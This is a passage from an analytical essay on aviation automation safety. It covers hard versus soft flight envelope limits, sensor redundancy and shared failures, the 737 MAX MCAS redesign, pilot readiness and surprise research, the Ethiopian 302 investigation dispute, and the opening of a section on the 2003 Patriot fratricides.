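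The hard limits disappear when the computers detect unreliable data. Defenders can therefore argue that the limits bind the pilot only while there is good reason for them, but this holds only for failures the computers can detect. On Qantas 72, Lufthansa 1829 and XL Airways 888T, the computers used false angle-of-attack readings and kept the protection nominally active. When the computers do detect a failure, as on Air France 447, the crew loses the protection just as it has to fly by hand with unreliable instruments.

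These points support a hard limit on angle of attack more than one on structural load, but only if the crew has a quick, documented way to switch off the angle-of-attack limit without first working out which sensors are wrong.

### Accidents prevented and accidents caused

Even a good argument for hard limits does not show how often they help. A list of known cases makes the protection look worse than it is, because accidents it causes result in wreckage or injuries and an official report, while a flight on which it prevents an accident usually lands on time and nobody investigates it.

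Airbus pointed out to the ATSB that the A320, A330 and A340 have lower accident rates than earlier generations of aircraft. This is weak evidence for hard limits, because newer aircraft also have better engines, displays and terrain warnings. It would be fairer to compare the A330 with Boeing's 777, which is also a newer-generation aircraft but has soft limits. However, fatal losses of control are so rare on either type that one accident more or less would change the result.

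A better method would start from flight data, which record when the protection activates. Analysts could count the activations, separate the true from the false, and estimate how many of the true ones would have ended in a crash without protection. If there were 1,000 true activations and one in 200 would otherwise have ended in a crash, the protection would have prevented five crashes.

The first two steps are feasible. Some airlines have already searched their recordings for vanes that stayed at one value, and gave the results to the BFU. The one-in-200 figure is difficult to estimate. Researchers could have crews fly the same situations in a simulator with the protection off, but pilots who are used to protection may let the aircraft get slower than they would if they had never had it. The estimate of crashes prevented would then include some that would not have been a threat if the protection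 had never existed. XL Airways 888T is an extreme example of this effect.

On the A330 and A340, the only known harm from false activations up to 2009 was the injuries on Qantas 72, where nobody died. Air France 447 stalled without protection, and 228 people died. Roughly compared, if the protection prevented even one stall of that kind in 28 million flight hours, it prevented far more harm than its false activations are known to have caused. It seems likely that it did, though nobody has shown it. The comparison does not show whether a soft limit would have prevented the same stall and spared the passengers of Qantas 72 some of their injuries.

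The balance also changes over time, because Airbus removed the specific flaws behind Qantas 72 and Iberia 1456, so those accidents should not recur, while the protection still prevents stalls. But reviews, simulations and test flights before certification had missed both flaws, and the flaw in the A330's filter had been in service for about fifteen years before a faulty air data unit exposed it.

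## Dependence on sensors: why more of them is not always enough

The A330's computers pitched Qantas 72 down because, for a moment, they accepted an angle-of-attack reading without comparing it with anything else. Every automatic function depends on sensors to some degree, but this was an extreme case, in which the system acted on data it could not check. A pilot who sees an airspeed of 60 knots at 35,000 feet can check it against the pitch, the thrust and the sound of the air, but a computer can only compare it with data its designers chose to connect.

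Adding sensors often helps, but it works less well if the same event can mislead all of them. Designers also still have to decide what the computer does when the sensors disagree.

### Wrong, strong and silent

*Wrong, Strong, and Silent* (2024), by the safety researchers Sidney Dekker and David Woods, starts from a warning that the mathematician Norbert Wiener gave in 1950 about literal-minded machines. Such a machine cannot tell whether its model of the world matches the world it is in. It can therefore respond exactly as its designers wanted to a situation that does not exist.

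Automation is "wrong" when its model does not match reality, "strong" when it has the authority to act on that model anyway, and "silent" when the crew can hardly see what it is doing, why, or what it will do next. On the two MAX flights that crashed, the stick shaker and MCAS both responded to the same false angle of attack. The stick shaker gave a loud warning but could not move the stabiliser, whereas MCAS moved it without showing the crew a message.

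Some people argued that the automation had not failed, because the MCAS software did what its specification required. Dekker and Woods reply that this counts only the software as the system and leaves out the vane that supplied the angle of attack and the pilots' means of noticing the problem and stopping it.

A more serious objection is that these accidents come from ordinary design errors with a known fix, and that MCAS only needed standard sensor redundancy. This is right about the MAX, where comparing two vanes would probably have prevented both crashes. But ten years earlier, another 737 crashed even though it had a second sensor that was reading correctly. Dekker and Woods think the objection misses a general risk, because any automation with high authority will eventually meet a situation its model does not fit.

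### Turkish Airlines 1951

On 25 February 2009, a Turkish Airlines 737-800 with 135 people on board was approaching Amsterdam from Istanbul. The first officer was flying under supervision in line training, and a third pilot sat behind the other two to help monitor the flight. The Dutch Safety Board traced the origin of the accident to the left of the aircraft's two radio altimeters. It read minus 8 feet, as if the aircraft were on the ground, and the signal carried no fault label.

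The automatic throttle took its height from the left altimeter and would have used the right one only if the left signal had been marked as faulty. It normally closes the thrust levers just before touchdown, when the flaps are out and the radio height is below 27 feet, so that the aircraft settles onto the runway. The false height triggered this at about 2,000 feet. The levers moved to idle and the word RETARD appeared on the pilots' displays.

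At first, idle thrust looked normal because the aircraft had joined the glide path (the radio beam that leads down to the runway) from above and had to lose height and speed together. The fault became dangerous only when the aircraft had slowed to its approach speed of 144 knots and needed thrust to hold it. By then the pilots were busy with the landing checklist.

The autopilot was using the right-hand altimeter, which was reading correctly. It held the aircraft on the glide path by raising the nose, and the speed kept falling. The autopilot was still flying the approach while another automatic system was carrying out the last step of the landing. Dekker and Woods cite the accident as a case of automatic systems working against each other.

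The 737 MAX originally had a similar gap. According to the FAA, its autopilot had no speed protection of its own on the glide path and relied on the automatic throttle. The autopilot could keep raising the nose even after the stick shaker had started. Since the 2020 software update, it normally disconnects after one second in that situation.

On flight 1951 the stick shaker started at about 460 feet. The first officer pushed the thrust levers forward but let go when the captain took over. The automatic throttle was still engaged and pulled the levers back to idle. The pilots set full thrust about nine seconds after the warning began, when the aircraft had already stalled. It hit a field about 1.5 kilometres short of the runway. Nine people died, including all three pilots.

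The investigators also faulted the crew, who did not notice the speed falling and continued an approach that the airline's rules required them to abandon. Boeing had known of earlier altimeter faults with the same effect and expected pilots to notice them in time.

Comparing the two altimeters' readings would have been enough. Boeing already had an automatic throttle for newer 737s that did not close the thrust levers for landing if the readings differed by more than 20 feet, but that version did not work on this older aircraft. The comparison cannot show which altimeter is right, but that hardly matters for this function, because the pilot can close the throttle by hand if it wrongly stays open before touchdown.

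### Two sensors, three sensors and shared failures

Suppose, for illustration, that a function should act when an angle is too high, and that each sensor has a 1 in 100,000 chance per hour of reading falsely high and the same chance of missing a real danger.

If the chance p that one sensor errs in a given hour is 1 in 100,000, the chance that two independent sensors make the same error in the same hour is p × p, or 1 in 10 billion. The chance that at least one of the two errs is about 2p, or 1 in 50,000. Three sensors form three possible pairs, so the chance that two of them wrongly outvote the third is about 3 × p × p, or 1 in 3.3 billion.

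| The function acts if | False activation, independent failures | False activation, 5% shared | Missed activation, independent failures | Missed activation, 5% shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only sensor reads high | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Both of two read high | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 51,000 |
| Either of two reads high | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 51,000 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 2 million |
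| Two of three read high | 1 in 3.3 billion | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 3.3 billion | 1 in 2 million |

Requiring two sensors to agree makes false activation far rarer but doubles the chance of missing a real danger, because either sensor can block the function. Letting either sensor trigger the function alone makes missed dangers far rarer but doubles the chance of false activation. A majority vote among three sensors reduces both errors and can keep working after one fails.

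The columns for shared failures assume that 5% of each sensor's failures have a cause that affects all the sensors at once, such as ice or a maintenance mistake. Five per cent of 1 in 100,000 is 1 in 2 million, and independent failures coincide so rarely that they add almost nothing to this. The second sensor therefore makes false activation about 20 times rarer, whereas it would be 100,000 times rarer if all failures were independent. A third sensor does not reduce false activation further, because the shared cause affects it too.

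In a fleet that flies 3 million hours a year, a single sensor would cause 30 false activations a year. Two independent sensors that must agree would cause one in more than 3,000 years. If 5% of failures affected both sensors at once, the pair would cause 1.5 false activations a year.

If even one failure in 100,000 were shared, shared failures would cause as many false activations as independent ones. To meet the limit for catastrophic failures, 1 in a billion per hour, at most about one failure in 10,000 could be shared. Confirming such a small fraction by observation would require records of tens of thousands of sensor failures.

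Redundant sensors can fail together. Ice blocked all three pitot probes on Air France 447, and on Lufthansa 1829 the computers rejected the one working vane because the two frozen ones agreed. Complex automation can also hide connections that make redundant parts behave like a single point of failure, as Rayo and colleagues found in a study of 18 aviation incidents and accidents, summarised by Woods (2025) in *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*.

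Sensors of different kinds usually share fewer failures than sensors of the same kind. The ice that freezes a vane does not affect an accelerometer inside the fuselage, so a less accurate sensor of another type may be a better check than a second vane.

### Which error is worse?

Bergstra and Burgess (2020), in *Candidate Software Process Flaws for the Boeing 737 Max MCAS Algorithm*, point out that an instruction to use both vanes, which seemed obvious after the MAX crashes, is ambiguous until designers decide which failure they most want to prevent. If MCAS is there to prevent stalls, missing a real one is the worse error, so it should act when either vane reads too high. If it only keeps the control column from feeling too light, a missed activation is tolerable and a false one is the main danger, so it should act only when both vanes read too high.

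Bergstra and Burgess thought it very plausible that MCAS was not meant to prevent stalls, mainly because Boeing had repeatedly said so, though other writers disagreed. The FAA's later tests support them, since the aircraft's behaviour in a stall met the rules with and without MCAS. Without MCAS, however, the column would feel too light to meet the rules, so it still matters if the system fails to activate when needed.

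Acting on either vane would also make the system act falsely more often, and better processing of the same data cannot prevent that. Designers would therefore have to make a false activation harmless in some other way, for example by limiting how far the function can move the tail. This part of Bergstra and Burgess's argument seems to apply to any function whose sensors may share a failure, whichever rule its designers choose.

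They preferred three vanes. With two, a disagreement leaves the aircraft without MCAS for the rest of the flight, and they argued that pilots would need simulator training for that. A third vane would let a majority keep MCAS working after one failure. This is a good argument for keeping MCAS available, but one more vane of the same type would give little protection against ice.

### How the redesigned MCAS uses two vanes

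Boeing classed an MCAS failure as a "major" hazard, which allowed the system to rely on one angle-of-attack vane. Curran, Kennings and Shin (2024), in *Analysis and Prevention of MCAS-Induced Crashes*, explain that the original version, which worked at high speed, acted only if there was both a high angle of attack and a high g-force, which a faulty vane cannot produce. The low-speed extension gave MCAS more authority but had no g-force check, so it relied on the vane alone.

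In 2015 a Boeing employee who checked compliance on the FAA's behalf asked whether a single faulty vane could make MCAS act wrongly. Boeing's test pilots dismissed the concern, according to Dekker and Woods.

The FAA's return-to-service summary of November 2020 sets out the changes.

| | Original MCAS | Redesigned MCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Vanes | One | Two; MCAS switches off for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time |
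| Start | The angle is above the threshold | The angle rises from below the threshold to above it while the pilot is flying by hand with the flaps up |
| After the pilot trims | Resets, and can make another full movement after 5 seconds | Pauses, then makes at most the rest of the same movement |
| Nose-down movement | Up to 2.5 degrees each time, with no overall limit | Up to 2.5 degrees per high-angle event, with a limit on the total |

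The 5.5-degree margin allows for manufacturing tolerances and normal differences in airflow between the two sides of the nose. The vane readings differed by about 21 degrees on Lion Air 610 and by nearly 60 on Ethiopian 302, so the comparison would have switched MCAS off. The new starting condition would probably have blocked MCAS too, because on both flights the false reading was already high before the flaps were up.

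If the vanes roughly agree, the computer takes the middle of three numbers: the left reading, the right reading and its own previous result. Suppose the threshold is 10 degrees and the previous result was 3. If the left vane reads 14 and the right vane reads 9, the middle value is 9 and MCAS does not start. It can start only when both vanes are above the threshold. Boeing chose the rule that Bergstra and Burgess recommend for a function that is not meant to prevent stalls.

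Two vanes with a shared error could still pass a comparison check. The frozen vanes on Lufthansa 1829 differed by only 0.4 degrees. If both vanes on a MAX read falsely high by a similar amount, MCAS could act, but it now stops moving the stabiliser while the pilots can still hold the aircraft level with the column alone, without the trim or cutout switches. The FAA also required that safety after a stabiliser failure not depend on how quickly the crew completes a procedure.

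MCAS still relies on a single vane in one situation, when the computers ignore the other because they have detected a broken circuit in it. The FAA accepted this because it considers a second, independent failure on the same flight extremely improbable, and because a false activation would be limited to one movement.

Boeing also made the two flight control computers check each other's trim commands. If the commands differ for a total of one second, the computer that detects the difference blocks the other computer's commands. Both computers use the same input data for this check, so it can catch a calculation error but not a false angle reading.

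When the angle-of-attack (AOA) vanes differ by more than 5.5 degrees, the SPEED TRIM FAIL light comes on. The AOA DISAGREE message appears only if they differ by more than 10 degrees for 10 seconds. A difference between 5.5 and 10 degrees can therefore switch MCAS off with no indication to the crew that the vanes are the reason.

### A third source without a third vane

Boeing has since developed another system, called enhanced angle of attack. Broderick (2023), in *Boeing Jump-Starts 737 MAX Angle-Of-Attack System Retrofits*, calls it a third source of angle-of-attack data and reports that EASA required it as part of agreeing to the MAX's return. Boeing's *Changes to the 737 MAX / Additional Updates* says that one regulator requested the system but did not make it a condition for returning to service. Both accounts can be true if EASA let the aircraft fly again on the understanding that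 the system would be added later.

The aircraft still has two vanes. Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026) describes five software monitors that check whether each vane behaves as expected for the phase of flight. At liftoff, a vane should swing briefly to a high angle, then return to near zero once the aircraft has picked up speed. A vane struck by a bird may jump to a very high angle, and its heater may stop drawing current. If a vane fails a test, the software blocks its data or substitutes a default value, and an AOA FAIL message shows the pilots which side is wrong. A new switch also lets them silence a false stick shaker.

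Unlike a comparison of two vanes, these monitors can identify the faulty vane, and they could in principle reject both if both behaved implausibly. But calling them a "third source" is generous, because most of the evidence still comes from the same two vanes. The monitors that Boeing describes in detail deal with take-off and bird strikes, and might not detect two vanes freezing at plausible angles during a climb, as happened on Lufthansa 1829.

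Boeing's engineers searched several million 737 flight records for vane failures and concluded that the new monitors would have caught every one. This result is encouraging, but it covers only failures that have already happened, which may not include a rare one that affects more than one vane at once.

The FAA certified the 737 MAX 10, the first model with the system, on 20 October 2026. New MAX aircraft must have it from October 2027 and existing ones by October 2029 (Ryan 2026, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*). The restrictions are based on a US law that makes Boeing pay, and they apply to aircraft registered in the United States, according to the FAA's *Safety Enhancements to Flightcrew Alerting on Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft*. Airlines already had more than 2,300 MAX aircraft by the end of June 2026 (Boeing 2026), so most of the fleet presumably still relies on the comparison introduced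 in 2020.

### Should the pilot or the machine have priority?

Curran and colleagues tested both versions of MCAS in an open-source flight simulator. They rebuilt the software from public descriptions and wrote scripts to act as the pilot. They simulated three kinds of error in a vane: a jump to a fixed value (as on Ethiopian 302), a constant offset (as on Lion Air 610), and a gradual drift. In other runs, the sensors worked and the simulated pilot pulled the aircraft into a stall.

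In the tests of sudden and constant sensor errors, the aircraft with the original MCAS crashed whenever the error was large enough to trigger the system and the pilot took 5 seconds to react. With the redesigned version, the aircraft survived every error in a single vane. But the original did better against pilot error. When the pilot pitched the nose up to 50 degrees and stalled, the original MCAS left about 5.6 seconds to start a recovery, because it kept pushing the nose down. The redesigned version acted only once and left about 3.9 seconds.

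Curran and colleagues conclude that giving fixed priority to either side is unsafe. Under the original design, MCAS could override a pilot who was right because of a false sensor reading, while the new design lets a pilot override MCAS even when the pilot is wrong. They propose a third version that decides case by case which side has priority. It makes two other estimates of the angle of attack, one from the aircraft's motion relative to the air and the wind and one from a model of how the aircraft flies. If the two estimates agree, it uses them to check the vanes. In the simulations, this version survived every error in a single vane and gave the pilot back the lost time in a stall. Curran and colleagues argue from the way its checks work that it would also catch errors in both vanes at once.

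The simulations are better evidence of how the designs compare than of how long a real crew would have. The simulated pilot corrected the trim by turning the hand wheel 3.5 times per second. At 18 turns per degree, undoing one full MCAS movement takes about 13 seconds. Real pilots also had electric trim and cutout switches. Curran and colleagues wrongly state that the original design had no switch to stop MCAS. The crew of Lion Air 043 took minutes to find the remedy and still landed.

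The stall test also measures MCAS on a task that Boeing says it was not designed for. Pitching the nose up 50 degrees is far outside normal airline flying, and the FAA found the aircraft's stall behaviour acceptable without MCAS. If that is right, it is reasonable to accept a loss of 1.7 seconds in an extreme stall to end the repeated false activations that contributed to two crashes. The same loss would be much harder to accept in a system whose main purpose was to prevent stalls.

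Deciding case by case still depends on sensors, because the estimates need other measurements, such as airspeed, which can also be wrong. When they disagree, Curran and colleagues' version discards the data and MCAS does nothing. Their design therefore still favours a missed activation over a false one whenever it cannot establish the true angle.

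## How ready the operator can be

The crew has to manage without an automatic function that switches itself off because its sensors disagree, and has to stop one that acts on false data. A design that relies on the crew to do either assumes that they are ready. To be ready, the operator has to know that the system exists, recognise that it has acted, know the response, and be able to carry it out in time and against whatever load the system has created.

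| Part | A crew that had it | A crew that lacked it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing that the system exists | Ethiopian 302, most likely | Lion Air 610 |
| Recognising that it has acted | Lion Air 043, after several activations | Turkish 1951, whose throttle had closed |
| Knowing the response | The second Qantas A330, which had a new procedure | Lufthansa 1829 |
| Carrying it out in time and under load | TAM in 2003, which lowered the nose at each stall warning | Ethiopian 302 |

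Pilots can learn from a manual that a function exists and from a written procedure what to do about it. Recognizing a failure depends more on clear alerts and on practice in telling one failure from another. Training helps pilots carry out a response, but it cannot give them the strength to turn a trim wheel that air loads are holding still.

A crew has to manage all four parts. If it has a 90% chance of managing each part, given that it has managed the ones before it, it will manage all four only about 66% of the time.

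### What Boeing assumed

Boeing used the same assumptions about pilots for the flight controls of all its models. The NTSB lists four that it applied to MCAS:

- Pilots readily recognise an uncommanded movement and can counter it by moving the controls in the normal way, without a special procedure.
- Countering it takes no exceptional skill or strength.
- Pilots act immediately to relieve heavy control forces, by trimming or by changing the aircraft's configuration or flight conditions.
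- Trained crews follow the procedures they have memorised.

These assumptions agreed with US rules and with the FAA's guidance on flight testing. The guidance assumed that a pilot would trim away a heavy control load at once, so it treated the duration of such loads as negligible. On Ethiopian 302, the pilots pulled with an average force of 94 pounds for about two and a half minutes.

Boeing concluded that pilots would notice a false MCAS activation from the moving trim wheel, the change in flight path or the heavier column. It expected them to be able to return to level flight with the column alone or with trim, and to treat continuous nose-down trim as a runaway stabiliser. An event that pilots can handle this way reduces safety margins and adds to their work, which is roughly the definition of "major".

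The conclusion about the column holds for one MCAS activation but not for several in a row. The conclusion about a runaway describes continuous movement, whereas MCAS stopped and started.

Classifying the failure as major also obscured how reliable crews would have to be. A major failure is allowed to happen about once in 100,000 flight hours, while the limit for catastrophic events is one in a billion hours. If the aircraft crashed whenever the crew responded wrongly, crews would have to respond correctly 9,999 times out of 10,000 to keep such crashes within that limit. Boeing did not have to show that crews were anywhere near that reliable, because the failure was classified as major partly on the assumption that they would respond correctly.

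### A simulator test without the alerts

Boeing checked its assumptions with pilots in an engineering simulator. The test moved the stabiliser at the same speed as MCAS, and for as long as MCAS could. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn and the nose drop, and felt the column grow heavier. When Boeing increased MCAS's authority in March 2016, pilots evaluated it again in a motion simulator, and the hazard classification stayed the same.

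The test did not include a faulty vane, so there was no stick shaker and no IAS DISAGREE or ALT DISAGREE alert. Boeing told the NTSB that it wanted to study the response to the stabiliser's movement, whatever the cause. This was partly reasonable, because an electrical fault can also make a stabiliser run away without setting off any of those alerts. But the test left out the conditions in which an airline crew was most likely to meet the failure. MCAS took its angle of attack from a single vane, so a false high reading was the most obvious way for it to activate wrongly, and on all three flights that reading also set off the stick shaker and both alerts.

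### Seven recommendations

In September 2019 the NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions had not adequately accounted for the effect of several alerts at once. The crews of the three flights had each responded differently, and none had responded as Boeing assumed. The NTSB's report dealt with how manufacturers predict what pilots will do. The board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, stressed that it did not analyse the actions of the accident pilots, according to AVweb's *NTSB Addresses Unexpected Pilot Behavior, Multiple Alarms*.

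The problem was known by 2002, when a joint study by the FAA and the industry found that nobody had a method for estimating how likely human error was with a particular design. The NTSB also compared the MAX crashes with Air France 447. After that accident, the French investigators had asked EASA to study a dedicated warning for that kind of failure. The recommendation was closed in February 2019, and EASA's response was rated only "partially adequate".

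The new recommendations in the NTSB's letter to the FAA (NTSB 2019) are numbered A-19-10 to A-19-16. The table lists them beside what regulators and the industry had done by late 2026. Some of these measures come from a 2020 US law and were not direct replies to the NTSB.

| Recommendation | Relevant action by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| 10: Have Boeing reassess the MAX with all possible alerts, and improve its design, procedures or training where needed | Redesigned MCAS, new procedures and simulator training in 2020; better alerting due on existing aircraft by October 2029 |
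| 11: Require the same for all other US-certified airliners | New FAA guidance in 2024, aimed at new designs and design changes |
| 12: Notify foreign regulators and encourage them to check their own processes | EASA has proposed changes on the same subject |
| 13: Develop methods for validating assumptions about pilots | Industry reports in 2023, 2024 and 2025; in 2024 the FAA still thought it unfeasible to quantify crew error |
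| 14: Write those methods into rules and guidance | The 2024 guidance tells manufacturers to verify that crews can recognise a failure and act in time |
| 15: Develop design standards for systems that show pilots which failure matters most | Specific requirements for false angle-of-attack data on the 737 |
| 16: Require such systems on airliners | A limited version on new 737s from October 2027 and existing MAX aircraft by October 2029 |

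The MAX has changed most. According to Ryan, the MAX 10 is the first airliner certified under the full 2020 law, which added requirements for safety assessments and for studying how crews use the aircraft. Progress on a general method is slower. The FAA had drafted its revised guidance by December 2022 and issued the final version in 2024. The final version still lets manufacturers assume a correct response to a recognisable failure. According to FlightGlobal, EASA has acknowledged that a "disparity may exist" between assumed and observed behaviour, and that this could invalidate a safety assessment.

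The General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA), a trade body, has done much of the work on methods. GAMA (2023) reviewed the recommendations that followed the MAX crashes and grouped its own proposals under twelve topics, including assumptions about crews, response times and the choice of representative pilots. GAMA also sent regulators in the US, Europe, Canada and Brazil *Predictive Flightcrew Human Error Analysis* (2024), a report on how to predict during design the errors that crews might make.

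A third paper, GAMA's *Role & Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluation & Tests* (2025), discusses which pilots should take part in simulator tests. The industry was still working this out six years after the NTSB asked for validated methods. A test pilot usually knows an aircraft's systems far better than a new first officer, so results from test pilots alone are little evidence of how airline crews would perform.

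### What surprise does to trained pilots

Even representative pilots may do better in a test than in flight, because they expect something to fail in a simulator. Casner, Geven and Williams measured this effect in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013). They gave 18 airline pilots three emergencies that pilots practise regularly: a stall, a sudden change of wind near the ground, and an engine failure on take-off. Each pilot faced every emergency both in its familiar training form and unexpectedly.

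The pilots responded correctly and much alike to events in the familiar form, but their responses were less appropriate and varied greatly when the same events came unexpectedly. Casner and colleagues attribute this to routine training, which gives pilots plenty of practice in responding but little in recognising an event and choosing the response, because they already know what is coming.

Landman and colleagues found something similar in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (2017). Twenty airline pilots practised recovering from a stall in a moving simulator, then faced one stall they expected and one they did not. They had more trouble following the recovery steps when the stall surprised them. They had only just practised the steps, so not knowing them is unlikely to explain the difference.

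Both groups were small, and the experimenters chose the situations, so we cannot estimate from the results how often airline crews fail. The results probably understate the effect of surprise, since a pilot in a simulator knows that nobody will die. They suggest that passing a scheduled check is weak evidence that a pilot will give the "immediate" response Boeing assumed.

#### Can pilots train for surprise?

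Training can prepare pilots for surprises to some extent. In *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events* (2018), Landman and colleagues had ten pilots practise with predictable scenarios and ten with varied, unpredictable ones. The second group did better when a new problem surprised them afterwards. This fits Casner and colleagues' explanation, because unpredictable practice forces pilots to recognise a problem before they solve it.

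Another approach is to train pilots to manage the surprise itself. Landman and colleagues (2020) taught pilots a short routine of calming down and observing before deciding what to do. The pilots who learned it made better decisions but did less well on actions they needed to take immediately. Such a routine would have suited the crew of Lufthansa 1829, who had almost an hour after levelling off, but it might be harmful in the first ten seconds of an MCAS activation.

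#### Manual flying

A pilot who recognises the problem may still be out of practice at flying by hand. Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). The pilots had mostly kept their ability to control the aircraft and scan the instruments, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed.

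*Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) was less reassuring about manual flying skills. In the study, 126 airline pilots flew a landing approach by hand in a simulator, without the flight director. Pilots from long-haul fleets, who make far fewer landings, generally flew it less accurately than those from short-haul fleets. The two studies can both be right, because a skill can decline measurably and still be good enough for a normal approach. Neither tested flying by hand at 35,000 feet with false airspeed readings, as the crew of Air France 447 had to do.

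More manual flying would be an obvious remedy, but in one of its *Audit Reports*, the US transport department's inspector general found that the FAA was poorly placed to determine how often airline pilots fly by hand. The agency also lacked a sufficient process for assessing how well pilots monitor automation, even though it was approving designs that relied on both skills.

### The dispute over Ethiopian 302

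Ethiopia's investigators named only MCAS in their probable cause for the crash of flight 302. The American and French investigators, who had taken part in the inquiry, agreed that MCAS was a cause but thought the explanation should also include the crew's performance. Both published separate comments, a step that Flightradar24's *Ethiopian ET302 final report released, NTSB and BEA issue comments* calls highly unusual.

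#### The case against the design

One broken vane gave the crew a lot of false information in the first few seconds of flight. The stick shaker started. On the captain's display, the bar that shows where to point the nose dropped to 10 degrees below the horizon, and within seconds the pitch bars disappeared from both pilots' displays. The EAIB found that the captain's airspeed appeared inside the red and black band that marks a dangerous speed. Before MCAS activated, the captain had also lowered the nose from 15 degrees to 7 or 8, close to the ground.

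When MCAS started, the crew worked out within 38 seconds that the trim was at fault and used the cutout switches. This was the main step in the instructions the FAA had issued after the Lion Air crash. Those instructions also mentioned electric trim, but only as something that "can be used" to reduce the load on the column before cutting the power. Following the main step left the crew with a column load well above the legal limit of 75 pounds.

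On this view, it is unfair to judge a design by what an ideal crew could have done with it. Boeing had promised that pilots could handle a failure without exceptional strength, but its software caused a failure that required it.

#### The case for including the crew

The BEA considers the minutes before MCAS activated just as important. When the stick shaker activates, pilots are supposed to follow a procedure they know by heart: hold the column firmly, disconnect the autopilot and automatic throttle, and lower the nose. The crew did only the last of these. The captain tried three times to engage the autopilot, first at about 350 feet, below the airline's 500-foot minimum.

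The IAS DISAGREE message should have led the crew to another checklist, under which they would have switched off the automatic throttle and the flight director and set 10 degrees of pitch and 80% engine power. Instead, the engines stayed at about 94% for most of the flight. Neither pilot mentioned the message, and the BEA thinks they most probably never saw it.

The captain also used the electric trim very little at first, pressing the switch for only two seconds after the first MCAS movement while pulling on the column with 100 to 125 pounds of force. Pilots who later flew the same situation in Boeing's engineering simulator felt it was instinctive to trim for as long as the column was heavy. The first officer had about 300 hours of flying experience and, in the BEA's reading of the voice recording, was overwhelmed from the moment the stick shaker started.

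In its comments, the NTSB argued that a crew following the existing procedures could have recovered the aircraft despite MCAS. French investigators agreed, and they had little obvious reason to protect Boeing, whose main competitor is based in France.

#### What the recorders can settle

The flight recorder shows that the electric trim still worked. During the second MCAS movement, the captain held the switch for nine seconds and reversed all of that movement but not the first one. The crew then cut power to the electric trim. The aircraft was about 1,400 feet above the airport's elevation, climbing slowly at 332 knots, with the trim at 2.3 units.

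The stabilizer had been at 4.6 units before MCAS started. The captain had held the trim switch for nine seconds, reversing about seven seconds of MCAS movement, or roughly 1.9 units. At that rate of about 0.2 units per second, returning to 4.6 would have taken about 11 more seconds, and probably less, because a faster aircraft needs less nose-up trim. MCAS would have stayed inactive during the trimming and for five seconds after it, so the crew could have trimmed first and then cut power to the trim motor. The NTSB is right that the aircraft was recoverable at that point.

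The recordings also show that nobody reduced the thrust, even when the overspeed warning sounded and the crew expressed surprise. The automatic throttle was stuck at its take-off setting, but the pilots could still have pulled the levers back. The extra speed made both the column and the hand wheel harder to move.

Other claims go beyond the recordings. The flight recorder did not log the two disagreement messages, so the BEA used calculations and the simulator to establish that they appeared. It inferred from the pilots' silence that the pilots missed them. The recorders also cannot show whether the pilots had read Boeing's instructions. The simulator pilots who found it natural to keep trimming presumably knew what they were there to study, and Casner and colleagues' experiment shows how much difference knowing in advance can make.

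The procedures were also less clear than a list of omitted steps suggests. A stall warning calls for lowering the nose, while the checklist for unreliable speed calls for 10 degrees nose-up. A crew just above the ground, with the stick shaker active and a speed reading it cannot trust, has to decide which one applies. The NTSB had described this difficulty in 2019, when it criticised Boeing for not testing which procedure pilots would put first. Having to choose could explain some of the confusion just after take-off, but not the thrust.

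On this evidence, a probable cause that names only MCAS is incomplete. The thrust and the unfinished trimming turned a very difficult flight into one the pilots could not save. But the NTSB's argument is about a crew that follows its procedures well. Two of the three crews that met this failure in service crashed, and a manufacturer has to design for the whole range of crews that will fly the aircraft.

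### Who absorbs the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure, even with little control over what the system did, and so protect the technology's reputation. The title refers to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Air France 447 is one of Elish's examples. The pilots were the last people to touch the controls, which made their errors easy to see, while the decisions that had left them unprepared had been made years earlier across several organisations.

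The pattern is real, but investigations should still examine crew performance, because training changes outcomes. The second Qantas crew isolated the faulty unit quickly because it had a written procedure, and pilots who practise with unpredictable scenarios cope better with surprises. Unless investigators examine why a crew struggled, their findings can't improve the next crew's training. John Lauber, a former member of the NTSB, says in AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* that the Ethiopian report should have explored much more fully why the crew had not taken effective action.

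Elish's argument is about blame and this objection is about causes, so one can accept both. If better preparation would have changed what the pilots did, whoever decided how to prepare them shares the responsibility. An appeal court in Paris reasoned similarly when it convicted Airbus and Air France.

In its comments on flight 302, the BEA lists the crew's errors and criticises the Ethiopian report for not tracing them to training, experience and the airline's organisation. Ethiopian Airlines had sent its pilots the information about MCAS only through Logipad, an electronic system that did not let the airline check whether they had read and understood it, and the regulators had not required anything more.

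## The same weaknesses in a weapon: Patriot in 2003

The US Army had also told the operators of its Patriot air defence system too little about how it could fail. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot missiles destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Both times, the Patriot crews' screens showed an incoming enemy missile. Hidden triggers, dependence on sensors and poorly prepared operators all contributed to the airliner accidents, and the two shootdowns show how far a weapon used in combat has the same weaknesses.

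### How a battery decides what to shoot

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station. The control station is a truck-mounted cabin where two soldiers sit at screens. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries. The radar follows each object in the air as a "track", and the computer classifies each track, mainly by how the object flies, as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile. Anti-radiation missiles home in on a radar's transmissions, so they threaten the battery itself.

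Identification friend or foe (IFF) is a further check, in which the battery sends a coded radio signal and equipment on a friendly aircraft replies automatically. A reply is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is an enemy, because its equipment may have failed or the battery may lack the right codes.

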